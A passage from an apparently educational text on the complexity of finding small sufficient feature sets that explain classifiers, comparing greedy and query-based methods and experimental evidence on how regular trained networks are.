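Even with unlimited access to a classifier, finding the best explanation may take too long. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compare how hard it is to find small sets of features that are locally or globally sufficient. A set is locally sufficient for an instance if keeping those features at their values in that instance guarantees the same prediction, whatever the other features are. It is globally sufficient if this is true for every instance.

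The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set when all features are yes/no. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and researchers believe Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still.

| Model | For one instance | For all instances |
|---|---|---|
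| Linear model | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and neural networks, the global problem is easier because it has only one minimal solution, which contains every feature that can change the prediction for some instance. A program can find it by starting with all the features and discarding unnecessary ones in any order. In the local problem, the order matters because one instance can have several minimal sets. For applicant 1, who has three favourable answers, the guarantor alone is sufficient, but so are income and record together, so a program that discards the guarantor first ends up with two features instead of one. A model with many features may have an enormous number of these minimal sets.

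In a linear model, each feature's contribution to one prediction is easy to calculate, so a program can keep the features that contribute most. But a global set of features has to work for every instance, and checking this can be as hard as finding out whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total.

A globally sufficient set often contains nearly every feature, so it may be a poor summary. *Unifying Formal Explanations* therefore relaxes the requirement and looks for the smallest set whose global relevance reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. A greedy method starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises relevance most. For the loan classifier, global relevance is 17/32 with no features, 13/16 with the guarantor, 7/8 with income as well, and 1 with all three.

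Adding a feature never lowers global relevance, but it can lower local relevance. For applicant 2, local relevance falls from 5/8 with no features to 1/4 with the guarantor answer. The paper proves that, for a fixed dataset with independent features, the greedy method finds a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. The factor depends on the data and on how strongly the features interact. For local explanations of neural networks and tree ensembles, no fast method can guarantee any such factor, even for a dataset with only one instance, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

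Koriche and Bounia object that a fixed dataset may cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so an explanation based on it can miss interactions elsewhere. The greedy method can also fail when features are relevant only in combination. For the earlier classifier that outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, adding either feature alone leaves global relevance at 1/2, the same as with no features. The method therefore has no basis for picking either, even though using both raises relevance to 1.

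Their own method looks for such combinations directly. If all answers and outputs are coded as +1 or −1, any classifier can be written as a weighted sum of products of features. When the features are independent and evenly split, the squared weights add up to 1, and a set K has a global relevance of

(1 + W(K)) / 2

where W(K) is the sum of the squared weights of all products that use only features in K, including the constant term. The "exactly one" classifier has a single product, which contains both features. The method estimates the large weights by querying the classifier and then searches for the best set of at most k features. For independent features with a finite number of values, it has a high probability of coming within a chosen margin of the best relevance.

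The running time grows moderately with the total number of features but very quickly with k. The paper's experiments used 16 yes/no features, k = 3 and a margin of 0.35. By the paper's formula, they took about 1.6 billion queries, even with a hundredth of the sample size that the proof requires. A problem this small has only 65,536 different inputs, so evaluating all of them would take far fewer queries.

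### Whether trained models are more regular

Most of these theorems allow for the worst classifier of a given kind, which training may rarely produce. Koriche and Bounia's experiments support this objection. They trained neural networks on nine datasets whose 8 to 20 features they had converted to yes/no answers. The greedy method found the best set in 211 of 270 runs, compared with 246 for their own method. The relevance of the greedy method's set was never more than 0.018 below the best possible. On an artificial classifier designed to mislead it, the greedy method stopped at a relevance of 0.75 in 28 of 30 runs with k of at least 3, although 1 was possible. The trained networks were far more regular than the artificial classifier, at least when the researchers treated the features as independent.

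Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simpler. The image test was also harsh, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually want to know about larger parts of an image.

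The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different questions. A network can be regular enough for a program to find its most important features, even if we can learn little from a SHAP value about what happens when one of them changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can't represent even some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions for groups of features instead.

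The number of instances needed also depends on who built the classifier and why. A developer debugging an ordinary network has some reason to expect regular behaviour, and can test a suspected pattern on new instances. An auditor has less reason to expect it if the company being audited controls both the classifier and the explanations, because the company could deliberately build in irregular behaviour that training seldom produces.
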